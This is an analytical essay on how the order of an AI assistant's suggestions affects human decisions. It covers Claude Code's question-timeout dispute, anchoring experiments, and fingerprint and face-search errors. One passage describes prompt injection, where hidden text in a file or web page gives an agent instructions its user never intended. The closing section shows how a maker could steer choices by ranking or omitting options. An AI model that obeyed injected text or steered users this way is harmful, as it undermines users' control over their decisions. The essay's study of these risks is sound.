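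Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, responded on the forum Hacker News, saying the change was his and apologising. He said many people had told him that questions were unexpectedly stopping long jobs, and that feedback within Anthropic on the timer had been good. He accepted that the timer should have been optional and that the company should have announced it in its list of changes. He also said he hadn't really meant the tool to be a safety gate, but that it had "evolved in that direction for some users".

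Several replies to Thariq explain how that happened. One user called the questions a last net against prompt injection, in which hidden text in a file or web page gives an agent instructions its user never intended. A question gives the user a chance to notice a problem before the agent goes further. The same user pointed out that people outside Anthropic are less likely to have the tools for long unsupervised jobs, which may be why the internal feedback was more favourable. Claude Code also asks users to approve or refuse particular actions, but it can ask which approach to take before any of those come up.

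Other users objected mainly to how Anthropic had made the change. They had discovered it by losing control of a decision, and they asked how one developer could alter a tool that many companies depend on without a notice in the changelog. According to one commenter, the title of the users' GitHub issue originally included the words "extreme danger". Another user reported that the agent had accepted an answer before they reached the question. The timer may not have caused this, because others in the discussion found that clicking on the terminal window to bring it to the front could select an option.

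Some users sympathised with the original aim. One left a job that should have run for hours, and came back to find that Claude had asked a question near the start and then waited. Users can weigh the time lost this way just as they weigh the time spent checking a top suggestion. If the agent's preferred option is right 90% of the time and a wrong choice takes three hours to undo, going ahead loses 0.3 hours on average, so it is better than waiting if the person will be away for an hour. The calculation changes when a mistake can't be undone. In the programmer's case, the assistant doesn't know the rule about customer data, so it would probably build the outside identity service it recommended. The company might not discover the problem until customers' data had left its servers, which is the same result as if the programmer had wrongly accepted the recommendation.

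Anthropic soon turned the timer off by default. Tsukuboshi (2026) reported on 5 July, in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, that users can choose 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or the default, "never". According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, the timer can be set only in a user's own configuration or one that an organisation deploys, so a downloaded project can't turn it on through its settings files.

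Accounts differ on what the agent does when time runs out. Anthropic says the dialog submits whatever options the person had already selected. Tsukuboshi says it takes the option preselected at that point, and warns that this may not be the one the user wanted. If the highlighted first line counts as selected, the top option is submitted automatically. If it doesn't, and the person had selected nothing, Claude decides, and it will probably follow the recommendation it wrote. The recommended option is therefore the likely outcome either way.

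Users of other coding tools have reported the same problem. In June 2026, a user of the AI code editor Cursor filed a bug report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, asking for a way to turn off its question timeout because some people never want the agent to proceed with defaults. Another report, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes a question that timed out while the user was typing. By the time the user clicked Continue, the tool had already reported the question to the agent as skipped, and the agent apparently discarded the answers. A commenter in the Claude Code discussion said that OpenAI was refusing to let users disable a 60-second timeout in Codex, and that some users had modified its open-source code to disable it.

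Anthropic's users can now choose either behaviour, but their choices probably won't reflect which one suits them. Many who would benefit from the timer will never open the settings, just as many employees who would have been better off saving 6% stayed at 3%. A forgotten question will still hold up these users' long jobs. Anthropic has accepted such delays rather than risk an agent settling a question that its user wanted to answer.

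## How the first suggestion seen shifts later judgement

Reading about the outside identity service first may change how a programmer judges a coding assistant's other three suggestions, even if the programmer reads all four and none is preselected. This effect is called anchoring. Researchers have studied it mostly with numbers, and only recently with text written by AI systems.

### The wheel of fortune

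The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100, asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

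A simple model treats the answer as a weighted average:

final judgement = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor,

where w is 0 if the person ignores the anchor and 1 if they copy it. The two anchors were 55 points apart and the two median answers were 20 points apart, so w is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. The model then implies that people would have said about 34% without the wheel. This assumes that both anchors pulled equally hard and that the two groups would otherwise have given the same answer.

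Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments changed only the order of a list. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers starting from 1 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The early numbers had more influence, even though all eight were on the blackboard. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people multiply the first few numbers and then don't raise the result far enough.

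Later research has mostly confirmed that numbers can anchor judgements. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a typical person given a high anchor would answer higher than about 80% of people given a low one. The effect stayed large after correction for publication bias. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the question, or when people had an incentive to be accurate. So the wheel of fortune, the most famous example, may not be typical.

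An AI assistant's first suggestion is not a random number, and some pull towards it can be sensible. Suppose the programmer's estimates of how long a job will take are typically wrong by 4 hours and the assistant's by 2. If their errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate weight on the assistant's estimate is

w = 4² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.8.

A programmer who gave the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.36 would be using it too little, but only if both estimates were for the same job. If the assistant's estimate is 2 hours to set up the outside identity service, that is weak evidence about how long the ready-made library will take. A programmer who would have guessed 10 hours for the library but gives the 2-hour estimate a weight of 0.36 will guess about 7 hours.

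That error would make the library look more attractive. Comparing the two could have the opposite effect, because even 7 hours seems long beside a 2-hour job. Knowing that the first suggestion affects later judgements is therefore not enough to predict whether it helps or harms the options below it.

### Why people stay close to an anchor

One explanation is that people satisfice: they start at the anchor and stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible, so they usually adjust too little. If the programmer would believe anything between 6 and 14 hours for the library, they will stop near 6 when they start from 2, and near 14 when they start from 30. If this is right, people will stay closer to the anchor when they are rushed or don't care much about the answer, because adjusting takes effort.

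Another explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To decide whether the library could take 2 hours, the programmer thinks of reasons why it might, such as good documentation. The programmer still has those reasons in mind when making an estimate. More time won't necessarily help if the programmer spends it on the same one-sided evidence. Looking for reasons why the job could take much longer should work better.

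Neither explanation has held up well. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 participants to test whether people with less time give answers closer to the anchor. They found no such effect. In two of the studies, participants used a visual scale or chose between two answers so that they could respond faster. The anchoring effect disappeared under these conditions, so those two studies are weaker evidence about how time changes it. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the adjustment model, although they expect some other version to succeed.

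The case for selective recall has also weakened. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result supporting it, and Bahník (2021) reported that anchors did not bring matching examples to mind. The anchoring effect is much better established than any explanation of it, so it is hard to predict what would reduce it.

### Reading an option and judging it

Anchoring can contribute to a position effect by changing how people judge later options, whereas a loss of attention makes people less likely to look at them. The position-based model assumes that the rest of the list doesn't affect how attractive an option is to the people who look at it, which is false if they judge later options against what they read first.

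Suppose half of all programmers read far enough down a list of AI suggestions to see a particular library, and 40% of those who see it would normally choose it. Its share is then 20% of all programmers. If a strong first suggestion means that only 30% of those who see the library choose it, its share falls to 15%. Getting everyone to read the whole list would raise its share to 30%, still below the 40% it would normally get if everyone saw it. That gap of 10 percentage points comes from how people judge the library after reading the first suggestion.

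Shuffling a list can hide the first item's effect on how people judge the rest. A good first hotel may make later ones look worse, and a poor one may make them look better. These changes would tend to cancel out across thousands of randomly ordered lists. Ursu's finding that rank barely affected whether people booked a hotel they had opened therefore doesn't rule out anchoring. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare lists that begin with a good hotel with lists that begin with a poor one.

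### An AI summary before or after the reviews

Online shops now show AI-written summaries of customer reviews, often above the reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether this order matters. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read Amazon's description of each product and rated it. They were then randomly assigned to read either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary, and they rated the product again after each source.

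The researchers rewrote each of Amazon's real summaries into a positive and a negative version covering the same features. Reading a summary before the reviews shifted people's attitude to the product in the summary's direction by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.39 points when they read it after the reviews. How likely they were to buy the product shifted by 0.82 and 0.38 points respectively.

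Negative summaries accounted for most of the difference. The table shows the shifts in attitude that follow from the study's regression estimates.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Positive summaries may have had less effect because people had just read a seller's description, which probably left them with a fairly good opinion. If so, their ratings had more room to move down the scale than up.

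Wang and colleagues interpret the results as anchoring on whichever source came first. But a general tendency to do this should have made the customer reviews more influential when they came first, and the reviews moved people about equally in either position. The pattern could also reflect sensible reading, since a summary of what customers say may add little for someone who has just read four reviews, while the reviews can still add a lot for someone who has read only the summary.

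The study also measured how far each source shifted people's judgement when they read it. An anchor should still affect judgement after people have seen everything else, but these shifts don't show how much of the summary's early influence remained at the end. Some of it probably disappeared, because reviews had more influence when they contradicted the summary.

People often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. A shopper who says they ignore AI summaries may therefore be mistaken.

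### An AI summary at the top or middle of a search page

A larger experiment measured opinions only after people had seen the whole page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four took no side. Most participants also saw an AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The rest saw no summary.

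The summaries shifted people's opinions even though they contained only information already in the results. On a six-point scale, a summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than no summary did, and a summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable.

Placement had a smaller effect. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle added 0.15 points (about 0.10 standard deviations) to the effect of a benefits summary and 0.26 points (about 0.17 standard deviations) to the effect of a harms summary. Only the increase for harms was statistically clear on its own. Placement had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

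If the overall effects are averages of the two placements, a summary in the middle of the page moved attitudes by about 0.3 points. Summaries at the top moved them by about 0.45 points for benefits and 0.53 for harms. So most of a benefits summary's effect, and about half of a harms summary's, didn't depend on the summary being at the top.

Xu, Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring. However, some participants may have lost attention and stopped reading before they reached the middle, which would also make the effect stronger at the top. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing that everyone had read the summary. The page was also static, with links that didn't work, so participants couldn't check a claim as they might in a real search.

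The effect of order was much larger in the shopping experiment, although the two studies asked about different things on different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The shoppers had to rate each product before they saw the second source, whereas people on the search page could read in any order and gave their opinion once, at the end. An early suggestion may have less influence when people can compare it with the others before giving an opinion.

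### Three good or bad suggestions at the start

A first suggestion could also affect how much people trust the ones that follow. Beck and colleagues tested this in their experiment on emissions figures, in which people checked ten suggestions one at a time. The first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions, four of which contained an error, in random order.

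People who started with three wrong suggestions were about as accurate on the next seven as people who started with three correct ones. They were no more likely to catch errors, and at most slightly more likely to change a correct figure. The experiment had 2,784 participants, enough to detect quite a small effect.

One possible reason is that people checked every figure afresh. They may also have had firm views about AI that three examples couldn't change. Participants who had been more favourable to AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions, which fits the second explanation. That comparison isn't randomised, and over half of the participants hadn't taken the survey.

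Some people may also never have noticed that the early suggestions were wrong, in which case the errors would not have reduced their trust. Beck and colleagues don't describe giving participants any feedback, and some kinds of error were hard to catch. People corrected simple spelling errors 82% of the time, but they corrected errors that required understanding the reporting rules only 31% of the time.

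Beck and colleagues cite Nourani and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. The null result is still useful evidence that a few early mistakes don't automatically make people more careful.

The experiment doesn't rule out an anchoring effect. Each new table came with its own suggested figure, which could have shifted people's judgements towards it whatever they thought of the first three. Measuring that effect would have required a group who read the same tables without suggestions.

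### More time to disagree

An earlier study did compare people with and without AI advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked people to predict whether students would pass a class, using details such as past failures and absences. They describe the person's judgement as a combination of the AI's prediction, the student's details and any prior leaning:

odds for the AI's answer = (odds from the details)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

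Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1, while someone anchored on the AI has a β (the exponent on the AI's odds) above 1. Suppose the AI predicts that a student will pass, and its record justifies odds of 3 to 1 for a pass. The student's details suggest odds of 4 to 1 for a fail, and the person judging has no prior leaning. Weighed correctly, the combined odds of a pass are 3 to 4, so the person should predict a fail. If β is 2, the person treats the AI's odds as 9 to 1, gets combined odds of 9 to 4, and wrongly predicts a pass.

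In the first experiment, 47 participants saw each prediction for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions to see whether people would notice. People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The study was small, and the margin of error for this improvement runs from 2 to 27 points.

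Rastogi and colleagues see this as evidence that time helps people adjust away from an anchor, which conflicts with the four later studies by Röseler and colleagues. But the findings may not conflict, because participants had ten facts to read about each student and extra time may have let them read more. A group working without the AI under the same time limits would have shown whether extra time also improved judgements when there was no anchor.

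The second experiment, with 479 participants, gives less reason to rely on time alone. The table shows how often people were right when the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low.

| What people had | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI prediction | 17.5 seconds (rounded to 18 for participants) | 36.4% |
| AI prediction | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
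| AI prediction and its confidence, "low" or "high" | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Giving people about 7 more seconds made almost no difference. Giving them that time and also telling them how confident the AI was helped somewhat, but no group received the confidence label without the change in timing. Accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all groups, so people gained about as much by following correct predictions as they lost by following wrong ones.

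The drop from 61.8% to 37.5% may reflect a reasonable response to false information rather than strong anchoring. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but its true accuracy in this experiment was 60%. If the 85% figure had been correct, someone who was right 62% of the time alone should have sided with the AI in most disagreements. The AI would have been right in about 78% of them if its errors were independent of the person's.

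The design also can't separate anchoring from automation bias. A β above 1 means people give the AI's prediction more weight than it deserves, which could happen whether they see it first or last. Varying when people see the prediction, or having them form a judgement beforehand, would help distinguish the two.

### From single suggestions to lists

None of these four experiments with AI output asked people to choose between several AI suggestions. Only the search-page experiment used a list, and the researchers moved the summary but not the results. The shoppers judged one product at a time, and the people checking emissions figures or predicting students' results judged one AI answer at a time.

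The results apply only partly to a programmer choosing among four suggestions from a coding assistant, because those suggestions compete with each other. A summary and the reviews below it describe the same product, so a bad first impression counts against that product. By contrast, a good impression of the outside identity service does not help the competing suggestion to use a library, and may even count against it.

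Numbers are the kind of anchor most likely to affect how people judge later suggestions, provided they measure the same thing. The programmer can compare later set-up times or monthly costs with the one on the first line, and someone comparing candidates from a face search might use the first similarity score in the same way. The meta-analysis found weaker effects when the anchor and the question concerned different quantities, so a set-up time should have little influence on what the programmer thinks a service will cost.

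The first description may also influence which questions the programmer asks. If it emphasises how little upkeep the outside service needs, the programmer may compare all four options on upkeep and forget to ask where each one stores customer data. Selective recall would predict this, but given the failed replications, it is a hypothesis to test experimentally.

Such an experiment could change only the first suggestion and keep the library's description and place on the list the same. Everyone would have to read all the options before rating the library. If its ratings differed depending on what came first, the cause would be anchoring or comparison, since everyone had read the same description.

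The way an assistant presents its suggestions probably matters too. Showing four short lines on one screen is more like the search page, where people could look at everything before giving an opinion. If the assistant proposes only the outside service at first, and offers alternatives only when the programmer asks, the situation is more like the shopping experiment. By the time the programmer sees the library, they may already have formed an opinion of the outside service or started planning around it.

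## Fingerprint and face examiners working from ranked candidate lists

Fingerprint and face examiners choose from machine-ranked lists at work. Most people in the experiments so far were students, shoppers or online volunteers, who had less practice and less at stake. Examiners' choices are also easier to check, because a fingerprint either came from a particular finger or it didn't, whereas the suggestions a programmer finds acceptable depend on what the programmer wants.

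### From a print to a candidate list

Examiners call a fingerprint left at a crime scene a latent print. To find out whose it is, an examiner marks features on it, and software compares them with the known prints in a database. The software gives each known print a similarity score and returns a candidate list of the 10 or 20 with the highest scores, best first. The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* explains that a trained examiner, not the software, decides whether any of them is a match. For each candidate, the examiner can conclude that the two prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that it is impossible to tell (an inconclusive result).

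Face searches work in much the same way but start from a photograph. Police use them to look for suspects recorded on camera. Passport offices use them to catch people applying under a second name, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes how Australian passport staff check a candidate list for a face that matches the applicant's.

The coding assistant's list had three acceptable options out of four, but a candidate list usually has at most one true match and often has none. The true match, if there is one, is therefore the highest-ranked acceptable option, and picking any other candidate is a false acceptance. The software returns the most similar prints it can find even if none matches, so an examiner may get a full list when the right answer is "none of these".

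### A test the examiners didn't know about

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a candidate's place on a list from an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) affects an examiner's verdict. They sent lists to 23 working examiners, who thought they were doing routine casework. A journal article on the research followed in 2012.

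Each examiner received 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. In about half of the lists, the researchers had inserted the true match at the top, high in the list, low in the list or at the bottom. Different examiners saw the same latent print with its match in different positions. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons.

They missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4%. A little under half of these misses were inconclusive results, and the rest were exclusions, which wrongly ruled out the right person.

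| Place of the true match | Missed in lists of 10 | Missed in lists of 20 | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (1st) | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| High (2nd or 3rd) | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Low (8th or 15th) | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Bottom (10th or 20th) | 23.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

Position had no clear overall effect. If position made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about a third of the time (p = .336).

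Position may still have had a modest effect. Examiners missed 26.2% of the matches at the top of the list and 28.6% of those lower down. The published percentages and totals imply that these groups contained 920 and 912 matches. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of moving a match away from the top runs from a 1.7 percentage point fall in the miss rate to a 6.5 point rise.

These counts also mean that the top candidate was the true match in a quarter of all lists, about three times as often as the candidate in any other position, so examiners had good reason to give it extra attention.

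### Quick comparisons

Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list. They missed more matches when they made quick comparisons, and position mattered more in those comparisons (p = .007). If the times in Dror and Wertheim's statistical model are in seconds, it predicts that an examiner who spends 10 seconds on a true match will miss it 48% of the time at the top and 65% of the time lower down. At 100 seconds, the predicted miss rates are 31% and 32%. At five minutes, the model predicts more misses at the top (24%) than lower down (20%).

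Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners miss more matches because they spend less time on lower candidates. But they varied only the position of the match and let examiners decide how long to look. An examiner may finish quickly because the true match looks wrong at first glance, so the short comparison may not be what causes the miss. The first comparison might also take longer because the examiner is studying the latent print for the first time. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge elsewhere in the report that the link between time and errors is only a correlation.

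The evidence for a position effect was weaker in a later experiment in the same report, which used new prints and some altered scores. Examiners missed 285 of 1,832 matches (15.6%), and the match's position in the list had no clear effect on misses (p = .884) or on the time examiners spent on the match (p = .299).

The examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, so neither result shows what happens when people stop reading early. In the reliability formula, this rule fixed c, the chance of reading on, at 1. Examiners who missed a match had still compared the right print with the latent one.

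### Why false identifications clustered at the top

The examiners made 49 false identifications in the first experiment, mostly at ranks 1 and 2. That is 1.3% of the 3,680 lists, or 0.09% of comparisons. The rate per comparison is bound to look low because a list can contain at most one match. Even an examiner who identified the wrong person on every list would have a rate of only 6.7%.

As many as 37 of the 49 may have been clerical errors, because the examiner had recorded more than one identification on the same list, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The other 12 also clustered near the top, although the pattern was no longer statistically clear in the lists of 20. Dror and Wertheim report the results with and without the possible clerical errors, because careless clicking could itself be an effect of position.

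The software puts the most similar prints at the top of the list, so examiners would make more mistakes there even if they ignored the ranking. Dror and Wertheim respond that some false identifications occurred when the true match was further down the same list. They argue that if similarity were the cause, false identifications would occur only on lists without a true match.

That doesn't follow. If the true match is a smudged print at rank 15 and a clear lookalike is at rank 1, an examiner could find the lookalike more convincing wherever it appeared. There were also very few such cases. In the lists of 20, examiners made four false identifications when the true match was present, and all four may have been clerical errors.

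A better test would move the lookalikes as well as the true match. Dror and Wertheim's second experiment reordered some of the lists, and its 31 false identifications again clustered near the top. But there were too few to test whether the clustering differed in the reordered lists, so the experiment could not separate the effect of position from that of similarity.

At least one later paper overstates the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners more often identified whichever print happened to be at the top, whether or not it matched. But the first experiment found no clear overall difference for true matches, and for false matches, the prints at the top weren't there by chance.

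### Changed scores

Dror and Wertheim's second experiment also changed the similarity scores shown beside the candidates. Spreading the scores further apart had no clear effect on how often examiners missed the true match (p = .186).

Reordering the list increased misses (p = .004), but it also changed the scores, lowering the true match's average from 2,936 to 1,539. Either its new position or its lower score could have made examiners doubt it. The third experiment also reordered lists, with no clear effect on misses (p = .568). A more complex analysis of that experiment linked scores and position to errors, though partly in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. Because the analysis included many combinations of factors, some of those links may be due to chance.

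### Brandon Mayfield, fourth of 20

Some laboratories let examiners stop once they find a match. The FBI's laboratory did in March 2004, when bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a latent print on a bag containing detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, searched databases covering more than 47 million people.

Green identified the candidate with the fourth-highest score on a list of 20, then stopped comparing the other candidates, as was the laboratory's usual practice. The print he had chosen belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The official record of Green's findings is *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

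A preference for the first candidate can't explain this error, because Green passed over three candidates with higher scores. Mayfield's background doesn't seem to have influenced the decision either. The list showed no names, and Green told investigators that he knew only an FBI number and that the print came from a left index finger.

The size of the search is a better explanation. Suppose one print in 100 million is similar enough to a latent print to fool a careful examiner. Comparing the latent print with one suspect's ten fingers would almost never cause a mistake. But a search of 47 million people's prints covers about 470 million fingers, so it would turn up nearly five lookalikes on average, and the software would put them near the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners may need a stricter standard for prints found this way, and they report finding no laboratory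 guidelines that provide one.

An examiner with 35 years' experience confirmed the identification. Others in the laboratory noticed differences between the prints. The head of one unit accepted Green's explanation, though he later told investigators that part of the latent print had given him "heartburn from the get-go". The FBI withdrew the identification after examining the prints of another man, Daoud. By then, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody. The FBI apologised to him and his family.

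Comparing the other 16 candidates might not have prevented the mistake, because the person who left the print may not have been on the list. But it could have shown Green how many other close matches the search had found.

### Picking one face from eight

Face examiners have a similar problem with lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or answer that the person wasn't there.

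| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Always answering "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly better than the first two groups, without ever finding a match. The review staff used this kind of software in their daily work, but those with more years in the job did no better. The time limit probably wasn't the main problem, because students in an earlier experiment with no limit were correct only 45% of the time for adult faces and 39% for children's.

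The specialists did better mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they picked the wrong face about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to say the applicant wasn't there. With only seven specialists, the study can't show whether training or natural ability explains their advantage.

White and colleagues' results show how much a reviewer can limit a good search system. Suppose the software puts the true match among the top eight 90% of the time, roughly what this software achieved in a separate test with police photographs. If the reviewer then recognises the match half the time, the two together will find it only 45% of the time. The results don't show an effect of rank, because White and colleagues put the candidates in random order.

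False alarms are a bigger problem in passport work than in the test, because few real lists contain a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. If reviewers wrongly picked a face on 10% of lists without a match, 400 applications would produce about 40 false alarms and only one fraud.

### Confidence scores beside faces

Police face-search systems often show a score for each candidate. To test whether these scores influence people, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults, none recruited as examiners, to compare a suspect's photograph with three candidates. The researchers chose similar-looking people who were presumably innocent, so the correct answer was that none was the suspect.

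The faces appeared in random order with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how similar each face was to the suspect on a seven-point scale, then picked one or answered "none of them".

| Place and score | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| First, 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Second, 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Third, 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

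Stewart and Kukucka attribute the differences in similarity ratings to automation bias. But as they describe the design, the first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so the higher ratings could come from the score, the position on the list, or both. Randomising the faces ruled out one person's closer resemblance to the suspect as an explanation, but separating the effects of score and position would have required varying them independently. The published peer reviews of the paper don't mention this problem.

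People picked the first face about as often as the third, even though the first also had the highest score, so there is no sign that position or score made people more likely to accuse someone. But with only 110 picks, the margin of error for the difference is about 15 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. In theory, position and score could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

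Oddly, people rated one face as more similar but did not pick it more often. Anchoring could explain this, as a similarity score of 98 out of 100 may have raised people's own similarity ratings without changing whom they thought guilty. Many participants may also have paid little attention, since only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

In a second task with different faces, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random details about each person's past. They kept the faces in a fixed order and varied the details, so no detail was tied to a position. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the person supposedly convicted of similar crimes, 26% chose the one who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% chose the one who had served in the military.

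In the task with scores, 74% of participants accused somebody, as did 57% in the task with personal details. All of these accusations were wrong. The study had no comparison group without scores or personal details, so it can't show how much this information contributed to the errors.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, provide clearer evidence that a system's decision can affect people's judgement. They showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces, some labelled "same person" or "different people". The labels shifted ratings by about one step on a seven-point scale. They changed how much similarity people required before calling a pair a match, without making people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A "same person" label therefore made people more likely to accept both true and false matches.

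Labels supposedly from a person influenced volunteers as much as those from a computer, although the volunteers trusted computers more. This suggests that they were responding to the presence of an earlier verdict, whether it came from a person or a machine. A high rank or score in a list might lower people's standard for declaring a match in the same way, but this experiment used only single pairs.

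### Robert Williams and the missing list

Sometimes the person making the final decision never sees the list. After a man stole five watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the city's police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a face search. The result led to the arrest of Robert Williams, who was innocent.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by Williams's lawyers, presents one side's case but describes the search report in detail. The report named Williams as an investigative lead and left out the system's confidence score and the other possible matches. The Detroit detectives asked for neither, so they had a single suggestion, with no alternatives to compare it with and no indication of how strong the match was. Rank can't have influenced them directly, because they never saw the ranked list.

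The report carried a warning, in capital letters, that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. The matching photograph came from an expired driving licence. The complaint says that Williams's newer licence photograph, also on file with the state, had not come up as a likely match, which was a reason to doubt the result. The detective knew about the newer photograph, because he used it in the next step.

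That step was a photo lineup of Williams and five other people. The detective showed it to a security consultant who had not been in the shop and had seen only the video. A colleague had already told her that there was a face-recognition match, and she picked Williams while comparing the lineup with a still from the same video. Her choice was not independent evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone who compared the photographs carefully might have picked him for the same reason.

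Police arrested Williams at his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. His lawsuit ended in a settlement in June 2024. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police must now have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they make an arrest on the basis of a face search.

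## What human selection from an AI's list does and does not control

A person who picks from an AI system's list makes the final decision, but how much they control the outcome depends on how they choose. Someone who takes the first acceptable option has less control than someone who compares all the options.

### The chooser's veto

Suppose the programmer always takes the highest-ranked acceptable option and never makes a mistake. Because of the company's rule about customer data, they will reject the outside identity service wherever it appears and take whichever of the other three options comes first. The programmer can therefore veto unacceptable options, but the ranking determines which acceptable option is chosen.

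The assistant's maker could exploit this without knowing the programmer's standard. Suppose the maker earns most from the outside service, less from the library and nothing from the other two, and lists the options in that order. The programmer rejects the service and takes the library, the most profitable option they would accept. This works for any standard, because when options are listed by profit, the first acceptable one is also the most profitable acceptable one.

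The veto matters most when few options are acceptable. If only one of the four passes, the programmer ends up with it regardless of the order, but if all four pass, the order determines the choice. A programmer who compares all the acceptable options and takes the best has more control, because the order then only breaks ties.

The ranking has less influence when the programmer overlooks acceptable options. If they overlook each one 10% of the time and always read on, the first acceptable option is chosen 90% of the time instead of always, and the next one 9% of the time. This doesn't give the programmer more control, because they are just as likely to overlook the options they would like better.

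False acceptances weaken the veto. If the programmer wrongly accepts an unacceptable option 2% of the time, a maker who always puts one first will get it accepted in about one in 50 lists. If the maker puts ten unacceptable options at the top of a longer list and the programmer keeps reading, the chance that the programmer accepts one of them rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The programmer also can't choose an option that the assistant leaves out. Perhaps the company already runs a sign-in server for its email, and using it would be better than anything on the list. An "Other" line helps only if the programmer thinks of the server. Leaving options out can steer even someone who compares every option listed. If the assistant lists the library with three options that send customer data elsewhere, a careful programmer will pick the library whatever the order of the list.

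Omissions don't have to be deliberate. Claude's question tool allows at most four options, so the assistant has to leave something out when more than four exist. The Detroit detectives who arrested Robert Williams never saw the other possible matches from the face search.

### Moving an option from last to first

Most people don't follow a strict rule, so the ranking usually has less influence than it would over a perfect satisficer. Suppose a list has five equally acceptable options, and people choose the first 40% of the time and the others 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the time, in order. These shares are made up for illustration. The maker's favourite, option E, starts in last place, and the maker moves it to the top without reordering the others.

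| Option | Share with E last | Share with E first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 15% |
| C | 15% | 12% |
| D | 12% | 8% |
| E | 8% | 40% |

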